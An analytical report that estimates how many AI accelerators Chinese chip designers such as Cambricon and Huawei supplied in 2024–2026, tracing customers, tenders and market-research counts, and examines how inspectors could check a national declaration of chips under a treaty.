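Cambricon's largest customer in 2024 bought 929.6 million yuan of goods, 79.15 per cent of the company's sales. Cambricon's 2024 report calls this buyer a long-term partner but doesn't name it. Most press reports that name the buyer say it was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Sales were spread much more widely in 2025, and four customers that Cambricon describes as new accounted for 70 per cent of that year's total.

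| Rank | 2024 purchases (million yuan) | Share | 2025 purchases (million yuan) | Share | 2025 purchases in accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 929.6 | 79.2% | 1,703.1 | 26.2% | 29,000 |
| Second | 104.3 | 8.9% | 1,401.0 | 21.6% | 23,800 |
| Third | 44.5 | 3.8% | 1,238.1 | 19.1% | 21,100 |
| Fourth | 20.2 | 1.7% | 763.6 | 11.8% | 13,000 |
| Fifth | 12.8 | 1.1% | 654.6 | 10.1% | 11,100 |
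| All others | 63.1 | 5.4% | 736.9 | 11.3% | 12,500 |

(The last column divides purchases by the average 2025 price of 58,760 yuan, so it assumes that every customer paid the same.)

Cambricon's five largest customers accounted for more than 80 per cent of its revenue in every period from 2022 to the first quarter of 2025, according to its *Prospectus for the 2025 Share Placement* (2025).

### The evidence for ByteDance

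Cambricon's annual reports don't mention ByteDance as a customer, but press reports do. Caixin Global's *Cambricon Books Another Booming Quarter as Domestic Chip Orders Soar* (2025) includes a digest, marked as AI-generated, that calls ByteDance Cambricon's largest internet client and says ByteDance had preordered about 200,000 chips. Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Chipmaker Cambricon's Breakneck Growth Starts to Slow* (2026) repeated both claims ten months later.

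The market research firm TrendForce says that ByteDance is reportedly Cambricon's largest customer overall. Wccftech's *Goldman Sachs Forced To Chase After China's NVIDIA Cambricon* says that nearly 80 per cent of Cambricon's revenue reportedly comes from ByteDance, which is very close to the share that the 2024 annual report gives for an unnamed customer. TechRadar's *Could Cambricon create a DeepSeek moment in AI hardware* says only that the largest client is believed to be a major cloud provider. A broker note by Chen and Li (2025), *Comment on the 2024 Annual Report and First-Quarter 2025 Results*, mentions the customer's large contribution in its headline, but not its name.

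Cambricon's 2024 report identifies which of its top five customers were new to the list that year, and the largest was not one of them. That customer must therefore have been in the top five in 2023, when Cambricon's sales excluding computing clusters were only about 105 million yuan. Most of the clusters go to city governments. Unless the customer had been buying clusters, its purchases rose about ninefold or more in a year. This would fit well with a large internet company that had tested the chips and then ordered them in bulk.

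Payment records also suggest that a city government is a less likely buyer. At the end of 2023, after a year of mostly cluster sales, customers owed Cambricon about 80 per cent of the year's revenue including tax. At the end of 2024, the figure was 23 per cent. Deliveries late in the year can't explain the difference, because 84 per cent of 2024 revenue came in the fourth quarter.

The customer could still be a server maker. Cambricon told the Shanghai exchange in December 2022 that it had built long-term cooperation with Inspur and Zhongke Kekong, which both make servers, so "long-term partner" could describe either of them as easily as ByteDance. If ByteDance ordered servers from Inspur, for example, and Inspur bought the accelerators, ByteDance would be the final user but Inspur would be the customer in Cambricon's accounts. ByteDance plausibly used most of the 2024 chips, but it is less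 certain that it bought them directly from Cambricon.

### Where the 2024 leader could be in 2025

Cambricon's largest customer in 2024 seems very likely to have been its third-largest in 2025. The company describes each as a long-term partner, and it calls the other four customers in the 2025 top five new. If they are the same customer, its purchases rose by a third, from 930 million to 1.24 billion yuan, while its share of Cambricon's revenue fell from 79 to 19 per cent. If they are not, the 2024 leader dropped out of the top five and bought less than the fifth customer's 655 million yuan. Its purchases would then have fallen by at least 30 per cent in a year when Cambricon's total sales rose more than fivefold.

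Cambricon's 2024 report distinguishes a new customer from an earlier customer that had just entered the top five, and its 2025 report makes the same distinction for suppliers. If Cambricon was as strict when it described its first, second, fourth and fifth largest customers of 2025 as new, none of them can be a buyer it had named by 2022. That would exclude Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Kingsoft Cloud, Inspur, Sugon and Kekong from those four places. Buying through a sister company shouldn't make them new either, because Cambricon counts companies under the same controller as one customer.

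Caixin Global's wording leads to another inference. If ByteDance was the third-largest customer and the largest internet client, the two larger customers, which bought the equivalent of about 53,000 accelerators, weren't internet companies. They could have been server makers, telecoms operators or state-backed computing companies. If they were server makers, the chips may still have gone to internet companies, including ByteDance.

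ByteDance's reported preorder of 200,000 Cambricon accelerators doesn't help to settle this. It was probably a purchasing plan under a framework agreement, so an analyst shouldn't count it as sales. At the 2025 price, the order would cost 11.8 billion yuan, nearly twice Cambricon's revenue that year. As the third customer, ByteDance would have received about 21,000 accelerators in 2025. Even if it had also taken all of the roughly 162,000 Cambricon sold in the first nine months of 2026, the order would still be incomplete. ByteDance didn't pay a meaningful deposit either, since Cambricon's advance payments from all customers at the end of 2025 would have bought about ten accelerators. The 2025 digest also put Cambricon's maximum shipments for that year at about 80,000, well below the roughly 110,000 implied by the company's annual report.

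### Did one buyer take 80 per cent of sales in early 2025?

No customer could have accounted for 80 per cent of Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025, although some press coverage applied the figure to that period. Revenue for those six months was 2.88 billion yuan, and the largest customer spent 1.70 billion in the whole year. Even if it had made all its purchases by June, its share would have been 59 per cent. For the third customer, the most likely match for the 2024 leader, the limit is 43 per cent.

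The simplest explanation is that journalists reused the 79 per cent from the 2024 annual report, which had the latest customer breakdown available when Cambricon published its first-half results.

The claim could still be true of a final user that bought through several companies. If ByteDance had ordered servers from two manufacturers, Cambricon's accounts would show each manufacturer as a separate customer. Reaching 2.30 billion yuan would have required at least two customers, such as the largest one and another that bought 0.60 billion. Cambricon lists server makers among its customers. Its 99 per cent share of direct sales is not evidence against purchases through them, because a manufacturer that builds the cards into its own servers would normally count as a direct customer.

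Purchases by several ByteDance subsidiaries wouldn't explain the gap, since Cambricon would have had to combine them.

So the claim is wrong if it refers to Cambricon's customers of record, and unproven if it refers to final users. Estimates of ByteDance's stock therefore shouldn't use it. At the 2025 price, 80 per cent of first-half revenue would correspond to about 39,000 accelerators, compared with 21,000 for the third customer's purchases over the whole year.

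### Cambricon's sales to cities

City computing centres were Cambricon's main source of revenue before 2024. The company sold them clusters, which combined its own cards or servers with other suppliers' servers, networking and storage. The December 2022 reply names the largest buyers:

| Year | Buyer | Revenue (million yuan) | Share of cluster sales | How Cambricon won the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
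| 2019 | Commerce bureau of the Hengqin New Area, Zhuhai | 207.1 | 69.9% | Public tender |
| 2019 | Xi'an Fengdong Yixiang Technology Services | 81.1 | 27.4% | Public tender |
| 2020 | Nanjing Science and Technology Innovation Investment | 265.5 | 81.5% | Public tender |
| 2020 | Wuxi Data Lake Information Technology | 52.7 | 16.2% | Negotiation |
| 2021 | Jiangsu Kunshan High-Tech Industry Investment Development | 450.4 | 98.9% | Public tender |

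The Hengqin, Xi'an, Nanjing and Kunshan projects brought in just over 1.0 billion yuan, or 62 per cent of Cambricon's revenue for the three years. One of the four buyers was a government office. The other three were companies, and their names and shareholders don't always make the link to the state obvious. According to the reply, the Kunshan buyer's main shareholder was the city's Chengbei Cultural Centre, so a search limited to ministries and state-asset agencies would miss that buyer.

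Cambricon's cluster sales peaked in 2023 at about 605 million yuan, or 85 per cent of all revenue. The company's 2024 report doesn't give the 2023 cluster figure, so this estimate subtracts its other sales from the 707.4 million yuan of main business revenue. The growth rates imply that the cloud line brought in 90.6 million yuan in 2023, the edge line 10.8 million, and licensing and other business 1.5 million.

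Cambricon reported no cluster revenue in 2024, although it still described the business. Its 2025 report doesn't list any either, and TrendForce puts the cloud line at 99.98 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026. Cambricon may have preferred to sell its scarce chips to customers that paid faster and didn't need a whole data centre built. Cities could also have kept buying its chips through server makers, in which case the sales would be counted in the cloud line.

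This change made Cambricon's customers much harder to trace. Cambricon earned about 95 per cent of its cluster revenue from 2019 to 2021 through public tenders. But it won every order from its five largest cloud customers through private negotiation in each period the reply covers, from 2019 to September 2022. A complete collection of China's tender notices would therefore have covered most of Cambricon's sales in 2021 but might have covered very few in 2025.

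### Matching a tender to revenue

An analyst can match the public notice of Nanjing's second purchase to Cambricon's accounts. On 31 October 2022 the city's investment company announced that Cambricon had won a 500.80 million yuan order for computing equipment, and the two signed the contract on 18 November.

In its December reply, Cambricon reported outstanding cluster orders of exactly the same amount, so it had no other cluster contract outstanding. If the price included 13 per cent value-added tax, as tender prices normally do, the order was worth about 443 million yuan in revenue.

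Cambricon probably booked all or nearly all of the Nanjing sale by the end of 2022. Its revenue that year was 729.0 million yuan. According to the reply, one customer's purchases of 31.6 million yuan made up 11.95 per cent of revenue for the first nine months, so revenue for those months was about 264 million. That leaves 465 million for the fourth quarter, compared with only about 93 million in the third. If Cambricon's other business brought in no more than that 93 million in the fourth quarter, at least 372 million yuan came from Nanjing, or 84 per cent of the order.

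The timing fits cities' purchasing cycle. According to the reply, they usually approve budgets in the first half of the year, hold tenders in the second half and accept the equipment in the fourth quarter. A city typically buys enough for two or three years, and Nanjing's previous order was in 2020.

The Nanjing order is hard to convert into a number of accelerators because its price included other companies' equipment. In the Kunshan project, Cambricon's own chips and cards accounted for about 65 per cent of the revenue. If the share was the same in Nanjing, they would account for about 288 million yuan, but the number of cards would still depend on the model and its price.

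Unlike nearly all vendor data, the notice gives a location, so an inspector would know to look for these chips in Nanjing. Tender notices can help show where a vendor's chips went, but adding those chips to the vendor's sales would count them twice. The chips in this notice, for example, are already in Cambricon's sales for 2022.

### Telecoms operators and banks

Cambricon says telecoms operators and financial institutions use its products at scale. Its 2025 report describes work for operators in different regions and projects, and its 2024 report mentions banks, insurers and fund managers. Neither report gives sales by industry.

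According to Cambricon's customer table, everyone except its largest customer bought a combined 244.9 million yuan of goods in 2024, equivalent to about 5,300 accelerators at that year's average price of 46,600 yuan. If ByteDance was the largest customer and kept its chips, all operators, banks and government bodies together could have received at most that many from Cambricon that year. The long list of industries in the annual report therefore describes a small part of the business.

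For 2025 the same method gives a limit that is too high to be useful. If ByteDance was the third customer, the other customers together bought the equivalent of about 89,500 accelerators. Some or all of the four new customers could be state-owned, or could have supplied state projects. Banks that bought directly and weren't in the top five received at most 12,500 accelerators in total, but banks often buy complete servers, and those chips would be recorded as sales to the server maker.

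Operators' tenders could narrow the range, since they often include the number of servers wanted. An order for 1,000 servers with eight accelerators each would mean 8,000 accelerators. But the quantity in a framework tender may be an estimate, and the operator may order less. The winning bidder is often a server maker, which may have bought the chips months earlier. An analyst would need the tender result, the server model and later delivery records to match the order to a chip maker's revenue.

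A tender for Hygon servers may not include any accelerators, because Hygon also makes CPUs. The company says its CPUs are widely used in telecoms, finance and other industries, and also suit government servers, according to the Chinese chip news site Laoyaoba. Unless a tender notice specifies DCUs, Hygon's accelerators, it is safest not to count any accelerators from it.

### Huawei's state projects

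Huawei's published accounts contain no customer table, so the best information about its buyers comes from the press. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reports that Huawei told customers it was ready to sell 200,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of 2025. Huawei had reserved about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. The story names Alibaba and Tencent among Huawei's major customers.

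The 100,000 reserved chips nearly equalled Cambricon's total sales that year. The report doesn't divide them between Huawei's cloud and the state projects, so the state's share could be anywhere from none to most of them. State-owned companies could also have bought some of the 200,000 chips on general sale, and governments can use Ascend chips without owning them by renting from Huawei Cloud.

Cities have bought Huawei's Ascend clusters too. Cambricon told the exchange in 2022 that Huawei was its main competitor for city computing centres and had a slightly larger market share. If so, Huawei's sales in that market were probably at least as large as Cambricon's 456 million yuan of cluster revenue in 2021. The comparison is rough because Cambricon was trying to sell shares at the time and had a reason to present itself as a close rival to Huawei.

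The method used for Nanjing doesn't work for an Ascend centre because there is no published Ascend revenue to compare with the notice. A notice may still give the price, the buyer and the planned computing power. An analyst could estimate the number of chips by dividing the planned computing power by the rating of one chip, after checking that both figures use the same number format. This would give the planned size of the centre but wouldn't prove that Huawei delivered the equipment.

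### The company on the invoice

Even when Cambricon names its customers, the final users can remain unknown. The December 2022 reply gives the five largest buyers of its cloud products for the first nine months of that year:

| Buyer | Purchases (million yuan) | Share of cloud revenue | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Company G" | 66.1 | 31.8% | Unknown; described as a software and IT services company |
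| Alibaba Cloud | 34.2 | 16.5% | Probably the final user |
| Beijing Zhongke Yida Technology | 33.1 | 16.0% | Probably a reseller |
| Zhongke Kekong | 31.3 | 15.1% | Server maker |
| "Company L" | 22.2 | 10.7% | Unknown; described as a technology services company |

In one of the most detailed customer lists that Cambricon has published, Alibaba Cloud is the only named company that probably kept the chips. An outsider could therefore link only 16.5 per cent of cloud revenue to a likely final user.

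Zhongke Yida bought 8.8 million yuan of cluster products in the same nine months, 74 per cent of Cambricon's cluster sales for the period. Its main shareholder is a private individual, and its business includes selling computer hardware wholesale. Knowing the buyer's name therefore doesn't tell us who ended up with the equipment, which could have been a university, a ministry or a private company.

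Server makers raise the same problem on a larger scale. In 2019 Sugon bought 81 per cent of Cambricon's cloud products. A year later it had left the top five customers and Kekong was the largest buyer, with 41 per cent. Hygon's accounts, which mask customer names, show what looks like the same switch after the American sanctions of 2019. Cambricon's tables name the customers in full, which makes it more likely that Hygon's "Company A" is Kekong.

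Kekong is also hard to classify as a state or private customer. The reply lists three Kunshan companies as its main shareholders, including the Kunshan High-Tech Group. Counting everything Kekong bought as state purchases would include servers it then sold to private companies, while excluding it would leave out any servers it sold to the government. The same choice for Hygon's Company A, which bought 8.15 billion yuan of chips in 2025, could move more than half of Hygon's revenue from one category to the other.

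Ownership and use can differ in city computing centres as well. A city's investment company may own the accelerators while local businesses and universities rent time on them. These chips count as state-owned, but their number is a poor measure of how much computing power the government itself uses.

### Military buyers and missing tenders

Military and security purchases are the least visible, because secret orders don't appear in public tenders and a chip maker may withhold the customer's name. Chips sold in the normal way still count in the maker's revenue and unit sales. An estimate of the total would miss military and security chips only if the maker left the sale out of its accounts or doesn't publish its sales.

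A military buyer could also have a server maker or reseller place an ordinary commercial order, and the chip designer might not know where the machines were going. In that case, even the designer's confidential register of withheld information wouldn't identify the final user, and an inspector would need the delivery records of the server maker or reseller.

Public tender records can disappear too, if a buyer removes the notice or stops publishing its results. Less information is lost when the supplier is a listed company. Cambricon's reply records the value of the Nanjing order and the dates of the award and contract, so those details would remain public if the city deleted its announcement. Huawei doesn't have to file such replies, so a deleted notice might have been the only public record of a purchase for an Ascend centre.

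## Adding the vendors into a national total

Chinese designers probably supplied between 1.2 and 1.8 million accelerators in 2025. This range is the sum of estimates for eight vendors, some much better supported than others. Cambricon's annual report gives an unaudited unit count that fits its audited revenue and inventory figures. Hygon, MetaX, Moore Threads and Iluvatar CoreX publish audited revenue, which an analyst has to divide by an assumed price to estimate units. For Huawei, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin, there are only analysts' estimates.

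| Vendor (thousands of accelerators) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (projected) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 400–507 | 700–812 | 1,144–1,500 | Analyst estimates |
| T-Head | No figure | 199–331 | 200–333 | Analyst estimate |
| Kunlunxin | No figure | 87–145 | 120–200 | Analyst estimate |
| Cambricon | 23–30 | 103–117 | 182–290 | Company's unit count; revenue ÷ price for 2026 |
| Hygon | 32–96 | 50–150 | 72–217 | Revenue ÷ price, with a guess at the accelerators' share |
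| MetaX | 12–42 | 27–94 | 57–243 | Revenue ÷ price |
| Moore Threads | 7–26 | 26–88 | 59–203 | Revenue ÷ price |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 6–22 | 16–54 | No figure | Revenue ÷ price |
| Sum | 480–723 | 1,208–1,791 | 1,834–2,986 | |

Huawei's range excludes two outlying estimates of 200,000, one from the *Financial Times* for 2024 and one from the US Commerce Department for 2025. The estimates for T-Head and Kunlunxin come only from the market research firm IDC, and the table uses a guessed error margin of 25 per cent either way for them.

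Hygon's likely range for 2025 was 50,000 to 150,000. The table scales that range to the other years in line with Hygon's revenue, which was 9.16 billion yuan in 2024 according to its preliminary results for 2025. Using Hygon's full range of 25,000 to 477,000 would widen the range for the 2025 sum to between 1.18 and 2.12 million.

For the three smallest vendors, the table uses the same lowest and highest prices as the Hygon estimates, 17,070 and 58,760 yuan. MetaX had revenue of 1.6 billion yuan in 2025, up 121 per cent, according to Caixin's *Chinese GPU Maker MetaX Doubles Revenue Amid Push for Domestic Chips* (2026). Moore Threads' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives its revenue as 1.506 billion yuan, up 243 per cent. Moore Threads also sells products used outside data centres, so its range is probably too high.

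The 2026 column extends part-year figures to the full year. Moore Threads' row, for example, doubles the first-half revenue of 1.736 billion yuan reported in Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). None of the 2026 revenue has been through an annual audit yet.

Adding up all the low figures assumes that every estimate is too high at once. If the errors were independent, the 2025 range would shrink to about 1.38 to 1.61 million. The wider range is safer, though, because the estimates for three vendors use the same assumed prices and those for two rely entirely on IDC, so their errors could easily be in the same direction.

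### What the market researchers count

IDC counted about 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. Nvidia supplied 2.2 million, AMD 160,000 and Chinese vendors 1.65 million. *Nvidia's Dominance in China Erodes* breaks down the Chinese vendors' shipments: 812,000 for Huawei, 265,000 for T-Head, and about 116,000 each for Kunlunxin and Cambricon. Of the Chinese vendors' total, Hygon's 5 per cent would be about 82,000 cards, MetaX's 4 per cent about 66,000 and Iluvatar's 3 per cent about 50,000. That leaves roughly 143,000 for Moore Threads, Biren, Enflame and the other Chinese vendors.

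Cambricon is the only vendor whose reported unit count can check IDC's. IDC's figure of 116,000 is 5 per cent above the estimate of 110,000 accelerators and 1 per cent below the 117,436 pieces that Cambricon reported, which include edge chips. IDC may have used the company's total, so the match doesn't show that its figures for T-Head or Huawei are equally good. IDC's Huawei figure is within 1 per cent of SemiAnalysis's 805,000. This agreement favours the higher estimates for 2025, unless the two firms relied on the same informants.

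IDC's newer count covers the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators and Huawei 572,000. For these to round to 34 and 28 per cent of the market, the total must be 2.01 to 2.02 million. T-Head had 7 per cent, Cambricon 5, Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3, so these four and Huawei shipped about 950,000. Moore Threads shipped between 50,000 and 100,000, according to Eastmoney's *Huawei's AI Chip Shipments in China Close In on Nvidia's* (2026). All Chinese vendors together must therefore have shipped between 1.0 and 1.3 million in six months, compared with 1.65 million in all of 2025.

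To reach the projected 1.5 million chips in 2026, Huawei would have to ship 928,000 in the second half, 62 per cent more than in the first. That is plausible, because IDC's figures imply an increase of up to 70 per cent between the two halves of 2025.

Cambricon's rounded share of 5 per cent means at least 90,000 accelerators, and Eastmoney puts the number below 100,000. The company's first-half revenue of 6.0 billion yuan would then be 60,000 to 67,000 yuan per accelerator, slightly more than in 2025. If that price holds and Cambricon meets its revenue target, it will sell about 203,000 to 225,000 accelerators in 2026. The table's high figure of 290,000, which assumes a return to the 2024 price, now looks unlikely.

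DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) seems at first to contradict IDC. Its 2026 forecast for Chinese vendors, which covers only "high-end" accelerators for cloud use, is 2.123 million chips. That is 136 per cent more than the year before, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. Huawei's 800,000 and Cambricon's 110,000 add up to more than that, even before counting T-Head, Kunlunxin, Hygon and the rest.

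The most likely explanation is that "high-end" excludes many of the chips that IDC counts. If DIGITIMES left out Huawei's older 910B, for example, Huawei would contribute about 600,000 chips and Cambricon 110,000. Other vendors would then have 190,000 high-end chips, about a quarter of the 722,000 that IDC attributes to them. Many of these vendors' chips are probably modest products, since dividing revenue by IDC's counts gives about 24,000 yuan per card for MetaX and 19,000 for Iluvatar, less than half of Cambricon's average. DIGITIMES may also have used a lower estimate for Huawei, such as Bernstein's.

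DIGITIMES can't have excluded every chip with slower memory, though. It expects Huawei to take more than half of the domestic market in 2026, or over 1.06 million chips if the share refers to DIGITIMES's own total. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 750,000 chips with high-bandwidth memory that year, so on those figures DIGITIMES must be counting some of the cheaper 950PRs as high-end.

| Source | Period | Chinese vendors' chips | What it counts |
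|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES | 2025 (derived) | 0.90 million | High-end cloud accelerators |
| IDC | 2025 | 1.65 million | Accelerator cards |
| Sum of eight vendors | 2025 | 1.21–1.79 million | Data-centre accelerators, as far as possible |
| IDC | First half of 2026 (derived) | 1.0–1.3 million | Data-centre accelerators |
| DIGITIMES | 2026 (forecast) | 2.12 million | High-end cloud accelerators |
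| Sum of eight vendors | 2026 (projected) | 1.83–2.99 million | Data-centre accelerators, without Iluvatar |
| Morgan Stanley | 2027 (forecast) | 4.8 million | Domestic AI chips |

Switching between the IDC and DIGITIMES definitions changes the 2025 total by a factor of 1.8, more than the spread between the low and high sums. If states agreed to report their "AI accelerators" without setting a performance threshold, a state could report the smaller number without lying.

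In a research note of 8 October 2026, summarised by Eastmoney, Morgan Stanley forecasts that China will meet 45 per cent of its own demand for AI chips in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, as domestic factories make more advanced dies and memory. The bank puts the 2025 share at 35 per cent, whereas Chinese vendors had 41 per cent of the cards in IDC's count. It may be measuring value or computing power, either of which would give less weight to cheap domestic cards.

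### From chips to computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2025 output was equivalent to about 530,000 H100s (450,000 to 620,000). Cambricon's 110,000 chips were equivalent to about 29,000 H100s, at 0.26 of an H100 per Siyuan 590. Huawei made about seven chips for every one Cambricon sold, but Huawei's output had about 18 times as much computing power.

Epoch AI doesn't track any other Chinese designer. It believes the companies it leaves out together account for less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which is a good reason to skip them in a world total. The gap is much larger for China, because the vendors it omits supplied 44 per cent of the domestic cards in IDC's 2025 count.

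If each of those vendors' chips is also equivalent to 0.26 of an H100, which is probably generous given their prices, they add about 188,000 H100-equivalents. That brings the domestic total to about 750,000, of which Huawei's share is 71 per cent. If their chips are half that powerful, the total is about 650,000 and Huawei's share is 81 per cent. By number of chips, Huawei's share was just under half.

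The conversion also changes which vendor matters most for the accuracy of the total:

| Vendor | Gap between low and high in 2025 (chips) | Gap in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| T-Head | 132,000 | 34,000 |
| Huawei | 112,000 | 170,000 |
| Hygon | 100,000 | 26,000 |
| MetaX | 67,000 | 17,000 |
| Moore Threads | 62,000 | 16,000 |
| Kunlunxin | 58,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 38,000 | 10,000 |
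| Cambricon | 14,000 | 4,000 |

The chip counts for T-Head, Huawei and Hygon are about equally uncertain. In computing power, Huawei accounts for 58 per cent of the combined gap, and its share would be larger if the range included the 390,000 H100-equivalents implied by Bernstein's estimate. Much of the uncertainty about Huawei comes from the split between models. Replacing 100,000 910Cs with 910Bs would leave the number of chips unchanged but remove about 42,000 H100-equivalents, more than Cambricon's entire output. An inspector who could see only one company's shipment records should therefore ask for Huawei's, broken down by model.

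Cambricon's small gap in the last column understates the uncertainty in its total, because it covers only the number of chips. Epoch AI based the factor of 0.26 on a reported speed of 512 trillion operations per second in the INT8 number format. It also cites a reported FP16 speed of 345 teraflops, which would make the chip worth about 0.35 of an H100. Using that figure would raise Cambricon's 2025 total from 29,000 to about 38,000 H100-equivalents. That increase of about 9,000 is more than twice the remaining uncertainty from the number of chips, for which Cambricon has the best count of any vendor.

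### How much rests on a unit count

Cambricon's 110,000 accelerators are 7 per cent of IDC's domestic total for 2025 and 12 per cent of the smaller total implied by DIGITIMES. So a unit count published alongside audited accounts covers roughly a tenth of the domestic chips supplied that year, but only about 4 per cent of their computing power.

Based on their revenue, the four other listed companies together sold at least 94,000 accelerators, using the highest assumed price and the lowest figure for Hygon. Adding Cambricon's minimum of 103,000 gives a floor of about 200,000 from the companies' own documents, or 12 per cent of IDC's total. Even this floor depends on an assumed maximum price and a guess about Hygon's product mix.

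The other 88 per cent depends on what analysts have learned from suppliers, customers and unnamed insiders. Those estimates may well be right, but a government could dispute them without contradicting any company's accounts.

### Testing a declared total

Suppose IDC is right that Chinese vendors supplied 1.65 million accelerators in 2025, and suppose an agreement requires China to declare how many domestic accelerators it added that year. If China left out 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, it would declare 1.35 million.

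The declaration would pass a simple comparison with the vendor table, because the table's low sum is 1.21 million. China could leave out about 440,000 chips, or 27 per cent of the true number, before its declaration fell below that sum. If the true number were 1.79 million, the top of the range, China could leave out about 580,000.

The 300,000 missing chips are 18 per cent of the domestic accelerators but about 31 per cent of their computing power, because a 910C has about 0.77 times the computing power of an H100, which is more than the average domestic chip has. A state that wanted to hide as much capacity as possible would leave out its best chips first, so a count of chips alone is a poor test of hidden capacity.

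A declaration broken down by maker would be harder to fake. If China omitted 300,000 chips from Huawei's total alone, it would have to declare about 512,000 instead of 812,000, well below the 700,000 that Bernstein and Mizuho both estimate. To stay within every vendor's range, it would have to spread the omission across several companies, lowering each figure by a plausible amount. It could hide very little of Cambricon's output, because omitting more than about 7,000 of its accelerators would conflict with even the most extreme reading of its annual report.

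China could still defend 512,000 by citing the US Commerce Department, which put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000. The department probably meant something narrower, but inspectors would have to argue about what an American estimate covered instead of about a Chinese document. If inspectors accepted only what companies had published, the minimum would be the 200,000 accelerators from the listed vendors. China could then declare 250,000 and omit 1.4 million without contradicting any published accounts.

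If every vendor published a unit count as informative as Cambricon's, with an error of about 6 per cent, the low sum in this example would rise from 1.21 million to about 1.55 million. Inspectors could then detect any omission larger than about 100,000 units, including the 300,000 missing 910Cs, provided the companies hadn't falsified their reports to match the declaration.

### Chips outside the vendors' records

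A full national declaration would also cover imports, which appear to outnumber domestic chips for 2025. IDC's figures for Nvidia and AMD add up to 2.36 million cards, or 59 per cent of the market.

| Missing from Chinese vendors' sales records | Evidence of its size | Effect on a stock estimated from their sales |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | IDC's 2.36 million Nvidia and AMD cards in 2025 | Too low |
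| Smuggled chips | 100,000 to a million H100s, by one estimate; may overlap with IDC's count | Too low |
| Chips that makers keep for themselves | About 100,000 of Huawei's 910Cs in 2025, by one report, including some for state-linked projects | Too low |
| Unsold stock | At most about 13,400 new accelerators at Cambricon at the end of 2025; unknown elsewhere | Too low |
| Retirements | Probably few so far, because most domestic chips are less than three years old | Too high |

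IDC also doesn't say which products its import figures for Nvidia include, or whether the advanced B200 and B300 are among them (Ifeng, *Nvidia's Share of China's Data-Centre AI Chip Market Falls to 34%*, 2026). The first licensed H200s didn't reach Chinese customers until August 2026, so they can't be among the 678,000 Nvidia accelerators that IDC counted for January to June. Those could be weaker cards that the export controls allow, H20s left over from earlier sales, or smuggled chips.

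The same question applies to the 2025 figures. IDC's growth rate implies that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million accelerators to China in the first half of that year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that spring at about $11,400 each, or roughly 400,000 chips. H20s sold in January would add some, but a large part of the 1.2 million must have been other accelerators.

The computing power these chips add depends heavily on the product mix. According to the Bernstein ratings that Epoch AI cites, an H20 has about half the processing performance of a Siyuan 590, so it's worth roughly 0.14 of an H100. If all 678,000 Nvidia chips in the first half of 2026 were H20s, they would add about 95,000 H100-equivalents, around a seventh of what they would add if they were all as powerful as an H100.

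Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in September 2026 that Nvidia's market share in China was hard to measure, but that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia on the figures Huawei could gather, according to Eastmoney. IDC's count still had Nvidia ahead in the first half of the year. Xu may have been looking at more recent months, or at a count that included fewer Nvidia products.

The uncertainty about smuggling alone could be larger than everything Chinese vendors made in 2025, and even perfect records from those vendors wouldn't reduce it. The draft treaty on superintelligence gives a range of 100,000 to a million smuggled H100s. That is a spread of 900,000 H100-equivalents, compared with total domestic output of about 750,000 that year.

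Foreign vendors' unsold stock can also inflate a national total. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably intended for China. An analyst working from production figures might have included them in China's stock, although Nvidia had not yet sold them. Some of them may be among the 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026.

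### Independent checks

Estimates of the chips in individual data centres offer a check that doesn't depend on sales figures. Amazon has disclosed a total for its Trainium2 chips, which makes it possible to test this method. Epoch AI estimated that two large American campuses held about 714,000 and 320,000 of the chips at the end of 2025. It then used rough estimates of the two sites' share of the chips used by the AI company Anthropic, and of Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips, to reach a total of 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure of 1.4 million was within that range, though the central estimate was about 36 per cent too high.

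The same method would probably be less accurate in China, where operators disclose less about their sites. Even for the American campuses, Epoch AI generally allows for an error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If an analyst estimated that a Chinese site held 100,000 accelerators, the real number could easily be anywhere from 67,000 to 150,000. Such an estimate could show that a large site was missing from an operator's declaration, which no vendor's accounts can do, but it couldn't show that the operator had left out a few thousand chips.

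The method would become more useful if China put more of its chips in very large clusters. In September 2026 the industry ministry published a five-year plan that calls for clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more cards, according to Eastmoney. The 1.0 to 1.3 million accelerators that Chinese vendors shipped in the first half of the year would fill only 10 to 13 clusters of 100,000. But if companies spread the same chips across hundreds of small server rooms, outsiders would find few of them.

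Other checks cover different parts of the total. Nvidia's accounts and American licence records can be used to estimate legal imports, but they don't show what happens to the chips after delivery. Inspectors could compare memory makers' deliveries with the output that Huawei and T-Head declared, which would help with chips that no outside customer buys. SMIC's capacity is less useful, because the upper limit it puts on output is too high and too uncertain to reveal an omission of a few hundred thousand chips. Owners' equipment registers would cover both domestic and imported chips, including smuggled ones if the owner had recorded them. Inspectors could match serial numbers in those registers against the makers' delivery records and look for chips that appear in only one of them.
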